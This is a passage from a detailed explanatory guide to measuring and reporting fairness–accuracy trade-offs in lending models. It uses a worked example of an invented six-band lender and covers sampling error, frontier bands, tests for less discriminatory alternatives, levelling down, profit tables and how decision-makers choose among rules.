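| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 to 1.2 points |

With 1,000 people, the lender can rule out a loss of accuracy much above 2 points, but can't tell whether the step loses any accuracy at all. In about one sample in eight of that size, the fairer rule would make no more mistakes than the old one. With 10,000 people, the loss is clearly real, but it could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the estimate. If the lender tested each rule on a different 1,000 people, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the lender would need nearly nine times as many people to match the precision of the paired comparison.

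The change in disparity is much easier to detect. Approving the band raises B's approval rate by 10 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points on 1,000 people. A lender with a sample of this size would find a clear gain in fairness and no significant loss of accuracy, and could wrongly conclude that the change did not reduce accuracy.

Comparing two slopes takes even more data. The next step, refusing A's 0.6 band, loses 0.12 points of accuracy per point of gap closed, compared with 0.08 for the first step. With 10,000 people, the margins of error are about 0.05 and 0.04, so the lender could show that each step loses accuracy but not that the second is steeper. It would need about 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in slope.

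### Small groups

Larger samples help only if they include enough people from the smaller group. The lender's original 25-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points on 1,000 people. If only 50 of them belonged to group B, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and doubling the number of people from group A would reduce it only to 7.1.

The true-positive-rate gap is estimated from less data because only repayers count toward it. In the lender's sample of 1,000, B has 184 repayers, and the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of 3.6 points.

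Noise also distorts the fair end of the curve. Developers usually report the size of a gap but not its direction, so chance differences in favour of either group count as disparity. If a rule truly approves 60% of both groups, the measured gap will still average about 2.5 points in samples of 1,000. The curve can therefore seem to stop short of perfect fairness even when the model has reached it.

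### The luck of the best model

Errors that average out across all candidates don't average out when the developer keeps only the best results. Suppose that 100 candidates are all as accurate as the baseline, and that each measured difference has a standard error of 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will look about 1.5 points more accurate than the baseline, which is nearly twice the loss the lender wants to measure. The best of ten would look 0.9 points more accurate. Models trained on the same records share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller in practice.

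A developer who draws a frontier picks the candidate with the highest measured accuracy at every level of disparity, which makes the whole curve look too good. The slope is also wrong if the candidates are spread unevenly along the curve. With 100 candidates at the accurate end and ten at the fair end, accuracy would appear to fall by 0.6 points between them even if there were no real loss. If most candidates were at the fair end, the same effect could hide a real loss.

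A separate test set removes this bias, but it has sampling error of its own, so the developer needs intervals there too.

### A band around the curve

Taufiq and colleagues, whose single network traces a whole curve, also work out how far that curve may be from the best achievable one. The best achievable curve shows the lowest disparity that any model of the same type could reach at each level of accuracy. They plot accuracy on the horizontal axis and disparity on the vertical axis, so lower points are better.

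Taufiq and colleagues hold out calibration records from training and use them to calculate margins for the network's accuracy and disparity at each value of λ. For the upper edge of the band, they combine the lowest plausible accuracy with the highest plausible disparity. Suppose the six-band lender measures 77.2% accuracy and a 15-point gap on 10,000 people. Subtracting a margin of 1.4 points from the accuracy gives 75.8%, and adding a margin of 1.9 points to the gap gives 16.9. The lender can then be 95% confident that some rule with at least 75.8% accuracy has a gap of no more than 16.9 points, because its own model is such a rule. The bound holds even if the model was trained badly, but it will be looser.

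The lower edge is harder to establish, because finding one model with a gap of 15 points doesn't rule out another with a gap of 10. Taufiq and colleagues take the highest plausible accuracy and the lowest plausible disparity, then subtract an allowance for better models they haven't found. They base the allowance on how far either of their two ordinary check networks outperforms the shared one. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the allowance shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. With limited data the allowance remains a guess, so the lower edge is less reliable than the upper.

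If a model lies above the band, another model probably exists that is at least as accurate and has less disparity. Chance could explain the differences between models inside the band. No model should fall below the band, so a developer who finds one there should suspect a lucky test sample or an allowance that is too small.

For example, Taufiq and colleagues tested one network on two different samples of the COMPAS records. One of the resulting curves looked worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%, but both were inside the band. A poorly trained network's curve was above the band.

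They then compared other fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw, using a tenth of each dataset for calibration. Across the four datasets, the share of results above the band was 45% for adversarial training, 35% for a method that adjusts finished models, 21% for the reductions method and only 2% for separately trained networks. No method had more than about 3% of its results below the band, which suggests that the lower edge was reasonable for the methods tested.

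The 95% guarantee applies to one point at a time. If a developer reads off twenty points, the chance that at least one is wrong may be well above 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among them keeps that chance at or below 5%. On 1,000 people, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

### Noise in the training data

Limited training data also affect the model itself. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, revised in October 2026, studies how far a fitted model is from the point its developer aimed for, and which group bears the difference. It uses one linear regression for two groups and defines disparity as the difference between the groups' average squared errors. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's error and looks for the model with the lowest weighted total.

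The ideal formula minimises the weighted total of the two groups' errors, so no fitted formula can have a lower total, but it can have a lower error for one group and a higher error for the other. The total is almost flat near its minimum, so a small mistake in the formula raises it only in proportion to the square of the mistake. Each group's own error isn't at its minimum there, so it changes in direct proportion to the mistake. A mistake ten times smaller makes the excess in the total a hundred times smaller, but the shift between the groups only ten times smaller. A developer can therefore come very close to the intended overall performance and still miss the intended balance between groups. In a simplified case with large samples, each group has roughly an even chance of a lower error than the developer intended.

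The paper also shows how to divide a fixed number of outcome records between the groups. A lender that knows the distribution of applicants' features, for example from its application files, should collect more repayment records from a group if that group has more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If the groups have equal weights and equally varied features, but the standard deviation of the noise is 50% larger in group B, 6,000 of 10,000 records should come from B. When the feature distribution is known, the loss from estimation doesn't depend on how much the best formula differs between the groups.

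It does depend on that difference if the lender must learn the distribution of features from the same records. In that case, the lender should collect similar numbers of records from each group when the groups differ greatly. The paper also bounds the error along the whole frontier at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as many records from both groups. The same kinds of error appear in an extension to logistic regression, which is closer to credit scoring.

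### Testing whether a better model exists

A reviewer may need to know only whether the current model could be fairer without being less accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, designed a statistical test for this. They start from the hypothesis that no permitted model is more accurate for both groups and also has less disparity. The analyst splits the records at random, searches for a better model on one part and tests it on the other. All three improvements must be statistically significant, so the overall p-value is the largest of the three. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if there were no real improvement.)

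An analyst who wanted a significant result could try several splits and report only the one with the lowest p-value. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, though splits of the same records would produce fewer because they overlap. Auerbach and colleagues recommend repeating the split and taking the median p-value, which must be below 2.5% for the result to be significant at the 5% level. They prove that with enough splits (seven, if the p-values are independent), this procedure is harder to manipulate than a single split, even if the analyst can secretly rerun the whole procedure.

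They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the riskiest 3% of patients in a care programme. The records covered 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 were Black. They measured accuracy for each group as the average number of chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had the following year, and disparity as the difference between the two averages. In the first of seven splits, a random forest trained to predict illness raised the average from 6.33 to 7.44 among enrolled Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 among enrolled White patients. The disparity fell from 1.19 to 0.09.

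Across the seven splits, the old algorithm's disparity ranged from 1.19 to 1.61 and the new one's from 0.09 to 0.43. The size of the improvement therefore depended partly on the split, but the median p-value was 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues tested for larger and larger improvements and established that the hospital could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. When they measured accuracy by healthcare costs instead of illnesses, the result was no longer significant.

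A result that isn't significant is hard to interpret, because the sample may be too small or the search may have missed a better model. The basic test also can't detect a trade that loses some accuracy. The six-band lender's baseline is already the most accurate rule, so any alternative would lose some accuracy. Analysts can also test for alternatives that lose no more than a stated amount of accuracy. The lender's first step lowers accuracy within group B from 78% to 76%, so it could pass a test that allowed a relative fall of 3%, given enough data.

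Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, test whether a model is on the frontier without first searching for a better one. They plot one group's error rate against the other's and estimate the boundary of the region that all possible rules can reach. They then mark every point that would improve on the current model, meaning that neither group's error rate is higher and the difference between the two rates is no larger. Because the reachable region is convex, a straight line can separate the two regions if the current model is on the frontier. If no line can separate them, a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test checks whether the data rule out every such line.

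Liu and Molinari also estimate the model's distance from the fairest point on the frontier, and test whether a ban on using group membership would make every available trade-off worse. The test relies on a result from Liang and colleagues. Under a mild condition, a ban makes the whole frontier worse if, among rules that use only the other features, the best rule for each group has a lower error rate in that group than in the other. In a later version of the work, *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier*, Molinari (2025) re-evaluates algorithms for hospital care and finds alternatives on the frontier that are both fairer and more accurate.

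The two tests suit different reviewers. Liu and Molinari's method considers every possible rule, but Auerbach and colleagues note that it can't handle restrictions such as a fixed number of places. Their own test allows almost any restriction, but it depends on a good search.

### When refused applicants have no outcomes

These tests assume that the analyst knows everyone's outcome. But the six-band lender has always refused people in B's 0.4 band, so more records of past borrowers wouldn't show how people in that band would repay.

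*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) offers two ways to deal with missing outcomes. The simpler one assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. The analyst can then give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, which isn't the case when a lender uses a strict cut-off.

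The other method, from Liu and colleagues, makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It applies when performance is measured by accuracy and disparity by the selection-rate gap. They check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative model that improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

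Approving a random sample of applicants from the band would supply the missing outcomes. Because the two rules differ only on this band, 400 outcomes from it would give the same standard error of 0.2 points as a full sample of 10,000 applicants, about 400 of whom would be in the band.

### A procedure for the developer

The developer should first decide how small a difference would matter, then choose the sample size. For the selection-rate gap, the smallest group needs at least 1,067 people for a margin of 3 points or 2,401 for a margin of 2, and somewhat more to account for the other group's sampling error. For the true-positive-rate gap, these numbers include only people who would repay. Only 46% of group B would, so a margin of 3 points requires about 2,300 applicants from B. If the group is rare, the developer can sample extra people from it, then weight the groups by their true shares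 when calculating overall accuracy.

The sample needed to detect a loss of accuracy depends on how often the two models disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level, the number of people needed is roughly 7.84 times the share of people on whom the models disagree, divided by the square of the loss. In the lender's first step, the share is 0.04 and the loss is 0.008, so the lender needs about 4,900 people.

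The developer then compares the finished models with a paired bootstrap. Each person in the test set has one row containing their group, their outcome and every model's decision. The developer draws rows at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original sample, then calculates the differences in accuracy and disparity between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each difference form its 95% interval. Drawing whole rows ensures that the models are compared on the same people.

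The developer should keep the sign of each group gap. Taking the absolute value creates a kink at zero, so Auerbach and colleagues' proof that the bootstrap works doesn't cover models with almost no disparity. The bootstrap interval also treats the models as fixed, so the developer can retrain them on several random samples of the training records to see how much the results depend on the training data.

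This comparison should cover only a few final candidates and use the held-out test set. If the developer compares five alternatives with the baseline, there is up to a 25% chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true value. Using 99% intervals lowers that maximum to 5%.

The bootstrap assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the test set, so the developer also needs to test on applicants from a later period. Suppose the first step loses 0.8 points of accuracy among 10,000 applicants from one year and 1.6 points among 10,000 from the next. The standard error of the change is about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The developer should report both years, since an average would hide the change.

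If an interval includes zero, the developer should report the estimate and the interval, and state that the test doesn't show whether performance changed. For the lender's sample of 1,000, the report would give a loss of 0.8 points with an interval from −0.4 to 2.0. Reporting "no loss", or reporting "a loss of 0.8 points" without the interval, would be misleading.

The upper end of the interval may matter more than whether it includes zero. If the lender's performance tolerance, the largest loss it will accept, is 2.5 points, the result from 1,000 people is enough to go ahead. If the tolerance is 1 point, even the result from 10,000 people isn't enough, because its interval extends to 1.2. When the test can't separate two models, as with Models 2 and 3, the developer should keep both on the list and let the lender choose between them on other grounds.

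## Building and reading the trade-off table

Once the lender knows which differences between rules are real, it can list the remaining rules in a table, starting with the baseline. The frontier computed from the six-band lender's risk scores gives four rows. Each row's name gives the approval rates in groups A and B, in that order, so 70/45, the rule in use, approves 70% of group A and 45% of group B.

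| Approval rates, A/B | Selection-rate gap | AIR | Accuracy | Marginal cost | True-positive-rate gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/45 (baseline) | 25 points | 0.64 | 78.0% | – | 12.5 points |
| 70/55 | 15 points | 0.79 | 77.2% | 0.08 | 3.8 points |
| 60/55 | 5 points | 0.92 | 76.0% | 0.12 | −5.6 points |
| 60/60 | 0 points | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.16 | −8.8 points |

Marginal cost is the number of points of accuracy lost for each point the gap shrinks, compared with the row above. These figures assume the scores are exact. A table built from real records also needs an interval around each estimate.

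### Reading the rows aloud

At 70/45, the lender approves 70% of applicants in A and 45% in B, and 78.0% of its decisions are correct. Among people who would repay, those in A are 12.5 percentage points more likely to get a loan.

Moving to 70/55 approves more people in B and changes nothing for A. The gap falls from 25 points to 15, and accuracy falls by 0.8 points, or 0.08 points for each point the gap shrinks. Applicants who would repay now have nearly the same chance of a loan in both groups.

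At 60/55, it also refuses some people in A whom it used to approve. The gap falls to 5 points, and accuracy falls by another 1.2 points, or 0.12 points for each point the gap closes. Repayers in B are now more likely to get a loan than repayers in A.

At 60/60, it approves a few more people in B, which closes the gap. This lowers accuracy by 0.8 points but removes only 5 points of gap, and repayers in A fall further behind those in B.

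The 70/55 rule has an AIR of 0.786, just under the 0.80 in the US rule of thumb. A lender can reach 0.80 without moving to 60/55, because the table's rows are only a few points on a continuous curve. Refusing eight people from A's 0.6 band is enough, as calculated earlier, and so is approving four people from B's 0.3 band, which raises B's rate to 56%. Either change adds 1.6 expected mistakes per thousand applicants, leaving accuracy at about 77.0%, but only the first denies loans to people the 70/55 rule would approve. When a target falls between two rows, the developer should add a row for it.

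The last column changes sign because the groups repay at different rates, 64% in A and 46% in B. To approve the same share of both groups, the lender has to accept lower scores in B, so it approves a larger share of the people who would repay in B than in A. At 60/60 it approves 87% of B's repayers and 78% of A's. If the developer dropped the minus signs, the column would read 12.5, 3.8, 5.6 and 8.8, and the last two rows would look as though the gap against B's repayers were widening again.

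A lender that judges fairness by the true-positive-rate gap has no reason to choose 60/55 or 60/60 over 70/55. The 70/55 rule dominates both because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap among repayers.

### Average and marginal cost

Closing the whole 25-point gap lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, an average of 0.112 per point of gap closed. Closing the last 5 points lowers it by 0.16 per point. The average helps in deciding whether to close the whole gap, while the 0.16 figure helps in deciding whether to close the remaining 5 points once the rest is closed.

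Suppose the lender's board is willing to give up to 0.13 points of accuracy for each point the gap shrinks. If it looks only at the average loss per point, it will choose 60/60, because 0.112 is below its limit. But the step from 60/55 to 60/60 loses more than 0.13 per point, so by its own standard the board should stop at 60/55. The average is the right figure only if the choice is between 60/60 and no change.

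The marginal loss of accuracy also depends on the disparity measure. With the AIR, the three steps lose about 0.056, 0.092 and 0.096 points of accuracy for each 0.01 added to the ratio. The last two steps lose almost the same amount by this measure, although one loses a third more than the other per point of gap. A developer who reports a marginal loss should state the units of both accuracy and disparity.

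### From percentages to people

A loss of 0.8 points of accuracy sounds small and abstract, so the developer should also report how many people each rule affects. The table below does this for 1,000 applicants. It includes a fifth rule, 70/70, which gives the groups equal approval rates without refusing anyone who now gets a loan.

| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
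| 70/45 (baseline) | 600 | 474 | 126 | 94 |
| 70/55 | 640 | 490 | 150 | 78 |
| 60/55 | 580 | 454 | 126 | 114 |
| 60/60 | 600 | 460 | 140 | 108 |
| 70/70 | 700 | 508 | 192 | 60 |

Moving from 70/45 to 70/55 means approving 40 more people in B, of whom about 16 will repay and 24 will default. The net effect on accuracy is only 8 extra mistakes, although the decision changes for 40 people. Moving on to 60/55 means refusing 60 people in A, of whom 36 would have repaid. The lender avoids 24 defaults, so the net effect is 12 extra mistakes. The final move approves 20 more people in B, of whom about 6 will repay.

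A lender with 50,000 applicants a year can multiply these figures by 50. For that lender, 70/55 would mean 2,000 more loans to group B and 1,200 more defaults each year.

Defaults harm borrowers as well as the lender. As Wilms and Heitz point out, metrics such as the selection rate count approval as worth the same to everyone, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose a default does a borrower two-thirds as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The 24 defaults among the 40 newly approved people then cancel out the benefit to the other 16, so group B as a whole gains nothing. For the 20 people approved in the final step, the benefit disappears once a default does 43% as much harm as a repaid loan does good. This ratio has not been measured because the lender is invented, but a real lender would need evidence on how default affects its borrowers' finances.

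Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. An approved applicant may turn down a loan because the interest rate is too high, and a rejected applicant may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Counting people doesn't remove this problem, but does make it easier to ask what happened to them.

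### Levelling down

Approving 40 more people in B and refusing 60 more people in A each narrow the gap by 10 points, so the two steps look the same in the gap column. Unless the lender has a limited number of loans to give, refusing people in A doesn't help anyone in B get one, and narrowing the gap this way is called levelling down.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the field by default closes gaps between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. Most researchers define fairness as narrowing those gaps while keeping as much accuracy as possible, which doesn't specify which group's results should change. In cancer screening, a developer can equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group. If the developer reports only the gap, readers can't see that some patients are worse off and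 none are better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as a share of cancers that the system must detect in every group. A developer then has to improve results for any group below the minimum and has no reason to worsen them for anyone else.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality as the goal but adds a floor for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. If the six-band lender sets each group's floor at its current approval rate, the most accurate way to reach equality is 70/70, where accuracy is 74.8%, 0.4 points lower than at 60/60. The lender makes 100 more loans than at 60/60, of which about 48 are repaid and 52 are not.

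A frontier based only on accuracy and the gap would leave out 70/70, because 60/60 has the same gap and higher accuracy. The developer therefore has to set the software to account for levelling down. *OxonFair* (2024), a free toolkit, has one option that forbids levelling down and another that maximises accuracy while keeping a chosen rate above a minimum in every group.

The most practical reply to the argument against levelling down comes from *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). Its co-authors Mittelstadt and Russell stand by the objection where resources are unlimited, but where resources are fixed, one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose the lender has money for exactly 600 loans and wants the worse-off group's approval rate to be as high as possible. It should keep moving loans from A to B until the rates are equal, since any remaining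 difference means that another transfer would help. The result is 60/60, which uses all 600 loans, as the baseline does. Levelling up and equality then give the same answer. Under the 60/55 rule, the lender makes only 580 loans, and Goethals and colleagues would call leaving the other 20 unused a form of levelling down. The 70/55 and 70/70 rules need more money than the lender has.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that setting a minimum rate also requires deciding what the minimum should apply to. That decision is as contestable as the choice of fairness metric. If the lender must approve at least 55% of each group, it has to approve all 40 people in B's 0.4 band. If it must approve at least 80% of each group's repayers, it needs to approve only 23 of those 40, and accuracy is 77.5%. If at least 75% of the people it approves in each group must repay, it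 can approve only 8 of the 40.

Some philosophers defend equality even when it makes someone worse off. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that critics misunderstand the levelling-down objection in some respects, and that egalitarians first need to explain the different ways inequality can be bad. On this approach, a lender would have to name the harm it prevents by refusing 60 people in A. It might be able to do so if both groups were bidding for the same houses, because each loan to someone in A would then make it harder for someone in B to buy. Such a harm is difficult to think of when the loans are for car repairs.

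The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a standard from Lazar and Stone that allows some loss to the advantaged group. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably compromising those for the advantaged one. The six-band baseline meets this standard because it is 78% accurate in both groups. Refusing A's 0.6 band would lower A's accuracy to 76% and leave B's unchanged.

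The objection is therefore strong against 60/55 when the lender can afford more loans, and much weaker when it can't. In either case, the developer should add a column for the number of people who would lose a loan. That number is 0 for both 70/55 and 70/70, and 60 for each of the other two alternatives.

### From accuracy to money

Managers often ask what each row means in dollars. Suppose every loan is for $10,000 and earns $1,000 if the borrower repays. The lender's profit is $1,000 for each repaid loan, minus the total loss on defaults. The table shows the profit per thousand applicants for three sizes of loss per default.

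| Rule | Default loses $1,000 | Default loses $2,000 | Default loses $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/45 (baseline) | $348,000 | $222,000 | −$408,000 |
| 70/55 | $340,000 | $190,000 | −$560,000 |
| 60/55 | $328,000 | $202,000 | −$428,000 |
| 60/60 | $320,000 | $180,000 | −$520,000 |
| 70/70 | $316,000 | $124,000 | −$836,000 |

Only the $1,000 column matches the accuracy table, and in that column each extra mistake loses $1,000. Anyone who multiplies accuracy points by a dollar figure assumes that a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns.

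When a default loses $2,000, the order of the rows changes. The 60/55 rule now makes more money than 70/55, because a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses $200 on average. It also has a smaller gap, so it dominates 70/55. The baseline is no longer the best starting point either. If the lender refused the 0.6 band in both groups, its approval rates would be 60% and 35%, the gap would still be 25 points, and profit would rise to $242,000.

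In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in German credit records. They took the rules with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal true positive rates, then recalculated each rule's profit and effects on borrowers. Many of the rules were no longer on the frontier under these measures. The developer should recompute the frontier with profit as the performance measure instead of adding a money column to an accuracy table.

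They also found that the loss depended heavily on the definition of fairness. With separate cut-offs for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit when the goal was to help the worse-off group as much as possible. When the goal was to give both groups equal benefit, it kept less than 75%.

The $7,000 column uses the assumptions of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a simulation with 10% interest and a 70% loss on defaulted loans. At those rates, a loan breaks even only if the borrower has an 87.5% chance of repaying. Every model in the simulation lost money. The baseline lost $180,000, while a model without access to the protected attributes lost $154,000 and had smaller gaps. The six-band lender would also lose money under every rule in the table, but it could earn $64,000 by lending only to the 0.9 bands. Since no lender would keep using rules that all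 lose money, the differences between rows don't show what fairness would cost a working lender.

A real calculation also has to account for loans of different sizes, the lender's borrowing costs, how much it recovers after a default and how long recovery takes. Customers who repay may take out another loan, so refusing them can cost the lender more than one year's interest. The developer should list these assumptions beside the table.

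### Ratios of performance to fairness

Some analysts prefer to summarise a trade-off in one number. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, use information value, a statistic that measures how differently a feature or score is distributed in two sets of people. It is zero if the distributions are identical. A high value means that the feature predicts well if the two sets are repayers and defaulters, or that it separates the groups if the two sets are the protected group and everyone else.

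They divide predictive value by group value, after adjusting both for sampling error:

ratio = (predictive value − *k* × its standard error) / (group value + *k* × its standard error),

where *k* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. For example, suppose a feature has a predictive value of 0.30 and a group value of 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.03. The plain ratio is 1.5, but the 95% version is 0.93. In their own data, which they simulated, the ratio for a mortgage feature fell below 1 at the 99% level. They conclude that one can then no longer say with high confidence that the gain in performance outweighs the loss in fairness.

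The adjustment is useful as a warning against noisy estimates, but it is stricter than its label suggests because it assumes that both estimates err in the unfavorable direction at once. In the example, the two values differ by 0.10. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.042, so the predictive value is significantly larger at the 95% level even though the adjusted ratio is below 1. More importantly, a ratio of 1 is a natural dividing line only if a unit of prediction is worth exactly as much as a unit of separation between groups, which the statistics do not establish.

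Dividing performance by disparity works even worse for whole rules. Accuracy divided by the gap is 3.1 at 70/45, 5.1 at 70/55, 15.2 at 60/55 and infinite at 60/60. A rule with no gap always has the highest ratio, however inaccurate it is. It makes more sense to divide the reduction in the gap by the loss in accuracy. The three steps between these rules close 12.5, 8.3 and 6.3 points of gap for each point of accuracy lost. With 10,000 test records, the same kind of 95% adjustment lowers the 12.5 to about 7.6.

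### "Knee" points

Another shortcut is to look for the "knee", the point where the curve bends and further gains in fairness begin to reduce performance much more. Sudjianto and Burakov give similar advice. They found that the first improvements in fairness lost little performance and the last ones lost a lot, and they expect most lenders to operate in the middle of the curve. They drew their curve by limiting the score's group value to between 0.1 and 3.0, and they recommend the middle, from 0.5 to 2.0. But the middle of a range depends on where the analyst chose to start and end it. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a group value of 0.5 would mean that a cut-off approving 60% of one group approved only about a third of the other.

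A common way to find a knee is to choose the row closest to a hypothetical ideal rule with the best accuracy and no gap, here 78.0% and 0 points. Which row is closest depends on how much a point of accuracy counts relative to a point of gap.

| Weight on accuracy | 70/45 | 70/55 | 60/55 | 60/60 | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 60/60 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 60/55 |
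| 10 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 70/55 |

An analyst can turn the first line into the last just by reporting mistakes per thousand applicants instead of percentage points of accuracy, without changing the rules or the applicants.

A different method draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and chooses the row furthest above it as the knee. Changing the units doesn't affect this choice, but changing the ends does. If the table runs from 70/45 to 60/60, the knee is 70/55. If the lender already used 70/55 and began its table there, the knee would be 60/55. The marginal cost in this example rises steadily from 0.08 to 0.12 to 0.16, so the curve has no sharp bend. A knee can be a reasonable place to start a discussion, but the lender still has to say why that trade is acceptable.

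### Common misreadings

Dominated rows belong in an appendix, because readers tend to treat every row of a table as an option. The exception is the baseline, which stays in the table even if another rule dominates it. Suppose the developer had included 60/45, which refuses A's 0.6 band and changes nothing for B. It has a 15-point gap and 76.8% accuracy, so 70/55 dominates it, with the same gap and 77.2% accuracy. A manager might still prefer 60/45 because it has only 102 defaults, compared with 150. If so, the developer should add defaults as a measure and recompute the frontier.

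A slope also applies only to the step it came from. The first step loses 0.08 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. At that rate, closing all 25 points would lose 2.0 points of accuracy, and at the last step's rate it would lose 4.0. The actual loss is 2.8. A firm that has tested only a small change therefore can't estimate the effect of a large one from the result, and an opponent of the change can't use the last step to show that the first would be ruinous.

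Curves from different datasets are not directly comparable. Goethals and colleagues measured how much precision six datasets lost when they equalised selection rates, averaged over every possible number of approvals. The loss ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a set of skin images to 6.9 on photographs of celebrities. Within a single dataset, it also changed with the share of people selected. When they added random noise to everyone's features in the Adult data, the model predicted less well and the loss from fairness shrank. In the extreme case, a six-band lender with no information about anyone would approve all its applicants. With no gap between groups, it would lose nothing by imposing fairness, but its accuracy would be only 56.8%. A flatter curve can therefore be a sign of a worse model, so a lender shouldn't present one as an achievement without also reporting accuracy.

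A table is most misleading when it has no baseline. If the six-band lender's table began at 70/55, closing the gap would seem to lose 2.0 points of accuracy instead of 2.8. If it began at 60/55, readers couldn't tell that 60 people in A would lose loans they can get today. Reporting only percentage changes causes a similar problem. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that its method cut a disparity in applicants' effort by more than 80% with only a modest fall in profit. Moving from 70/45 to 60/55 also cuts the gap by 80%, but a reader needs the original 25 points to know that 5 remain. The paper does include a row for the model with no fairness penalty, and gives the spread over five training runs. In that row, accuracy is 71.9% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while AUC is 0.724 with a standard deviation of only 0.011. A small change in accuracy would therefore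 mean little, and AUC is the better column for comparing the rows.

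## Presenting the choice to those who decide and those affected

Someone must choose one of the rules in the six-band lender's table. A developer can work out which rules are possible and how much accuracy each one loses, and a reviewer can check the results. Whether a 10-point reduction in the gap justifies 24 more defaults per thousand applicants is a value judgement, and modelling skill gives a developer no special authority to make it.

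At a private lender, that authority belongs to a named executive or committee that answers for the firm's money and its treatment of customers. Their choice affects other people's access to credit as well as the firm's profit, so lawmakers and regulators set limits on it. In a court system or welfare agency, the choice belongs to officials who answer to the public. In either case, the decision-maker should consult the people affected, but a vote among them wouldn't settle the matter. At the lender, for example, group A makes up 60% of applicants and could outvote group B whenever their interests conflicted.

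Before the search begins, the decision-maker should also approve the fairness metric, the groups, the label and any use of levelling down, rather than only picking a row at the end.

### Who needs which information

Executives need a few realistic options, with the effect of each on customers, profit and legal risk. Compliance staff must be able to challenge that shortlist, so they should see every candidate model, the gaps for every protected group and the limits of the search. A regulator needs enough data to repeat the calculation. For the six-band lender, that means the twelve head-counts behind the frontier and the repayment records that support the scores.

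Applicants need to know how the rule treats people like them, why the lender refused them and how to challenge the decision, so a frontier is of little use to them. The lender could tell them that it now approves 75 of every 100 people in group B who would repay, and that the 70/55 rule would raise this to 84, compared with 88 in group A.

People affected by a decision may also want a person to hear their case. In 2025, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 US residents for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026). In a mortgage scenario, 72.5% found it acceptable for an employee to assess an applicant's risk, compared with 46.2% for an automated system. Participants valued an employee's ability to consider circumstances missing from the data, such as an immigrant's short credit history, but also worried about employees' prejudices and moods.

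### How US lenders choose

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations in US finance. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Staff typically start by ranking models according to their likely effect on customers. They check each model's inputs for race, sex and close substitutes, and some firms sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. They then test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for gaps between groups. If a gap is too large, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.

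Firms vary widely in how thoroughly they do this search. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining, a method that several considered outdated. A few firms train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. A lawyer at another firm said the firm often doesn't run statistical tests on models that use ordinary credit data, partly because staff aren't sure what they would change.

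The business side usually decides how much performance the firm will give up for fairness. The fair-lending team advises, but an executive can reject an alternative model and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Firms almost never had a fixed rule for how much to give up. Instead, staff responsible for model performance argued each case with staff responsible for fair lending. Firms measured the performance loss in AUC, KS, accuracy or dollars.

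Some firms accept no loss of predictive performance. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change". Another interviewee knew modellers who would reject an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 because the baseline model's was 0.50. Others reportedly argued that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, although a difference that small is far below the sampling error of any realistic test set.

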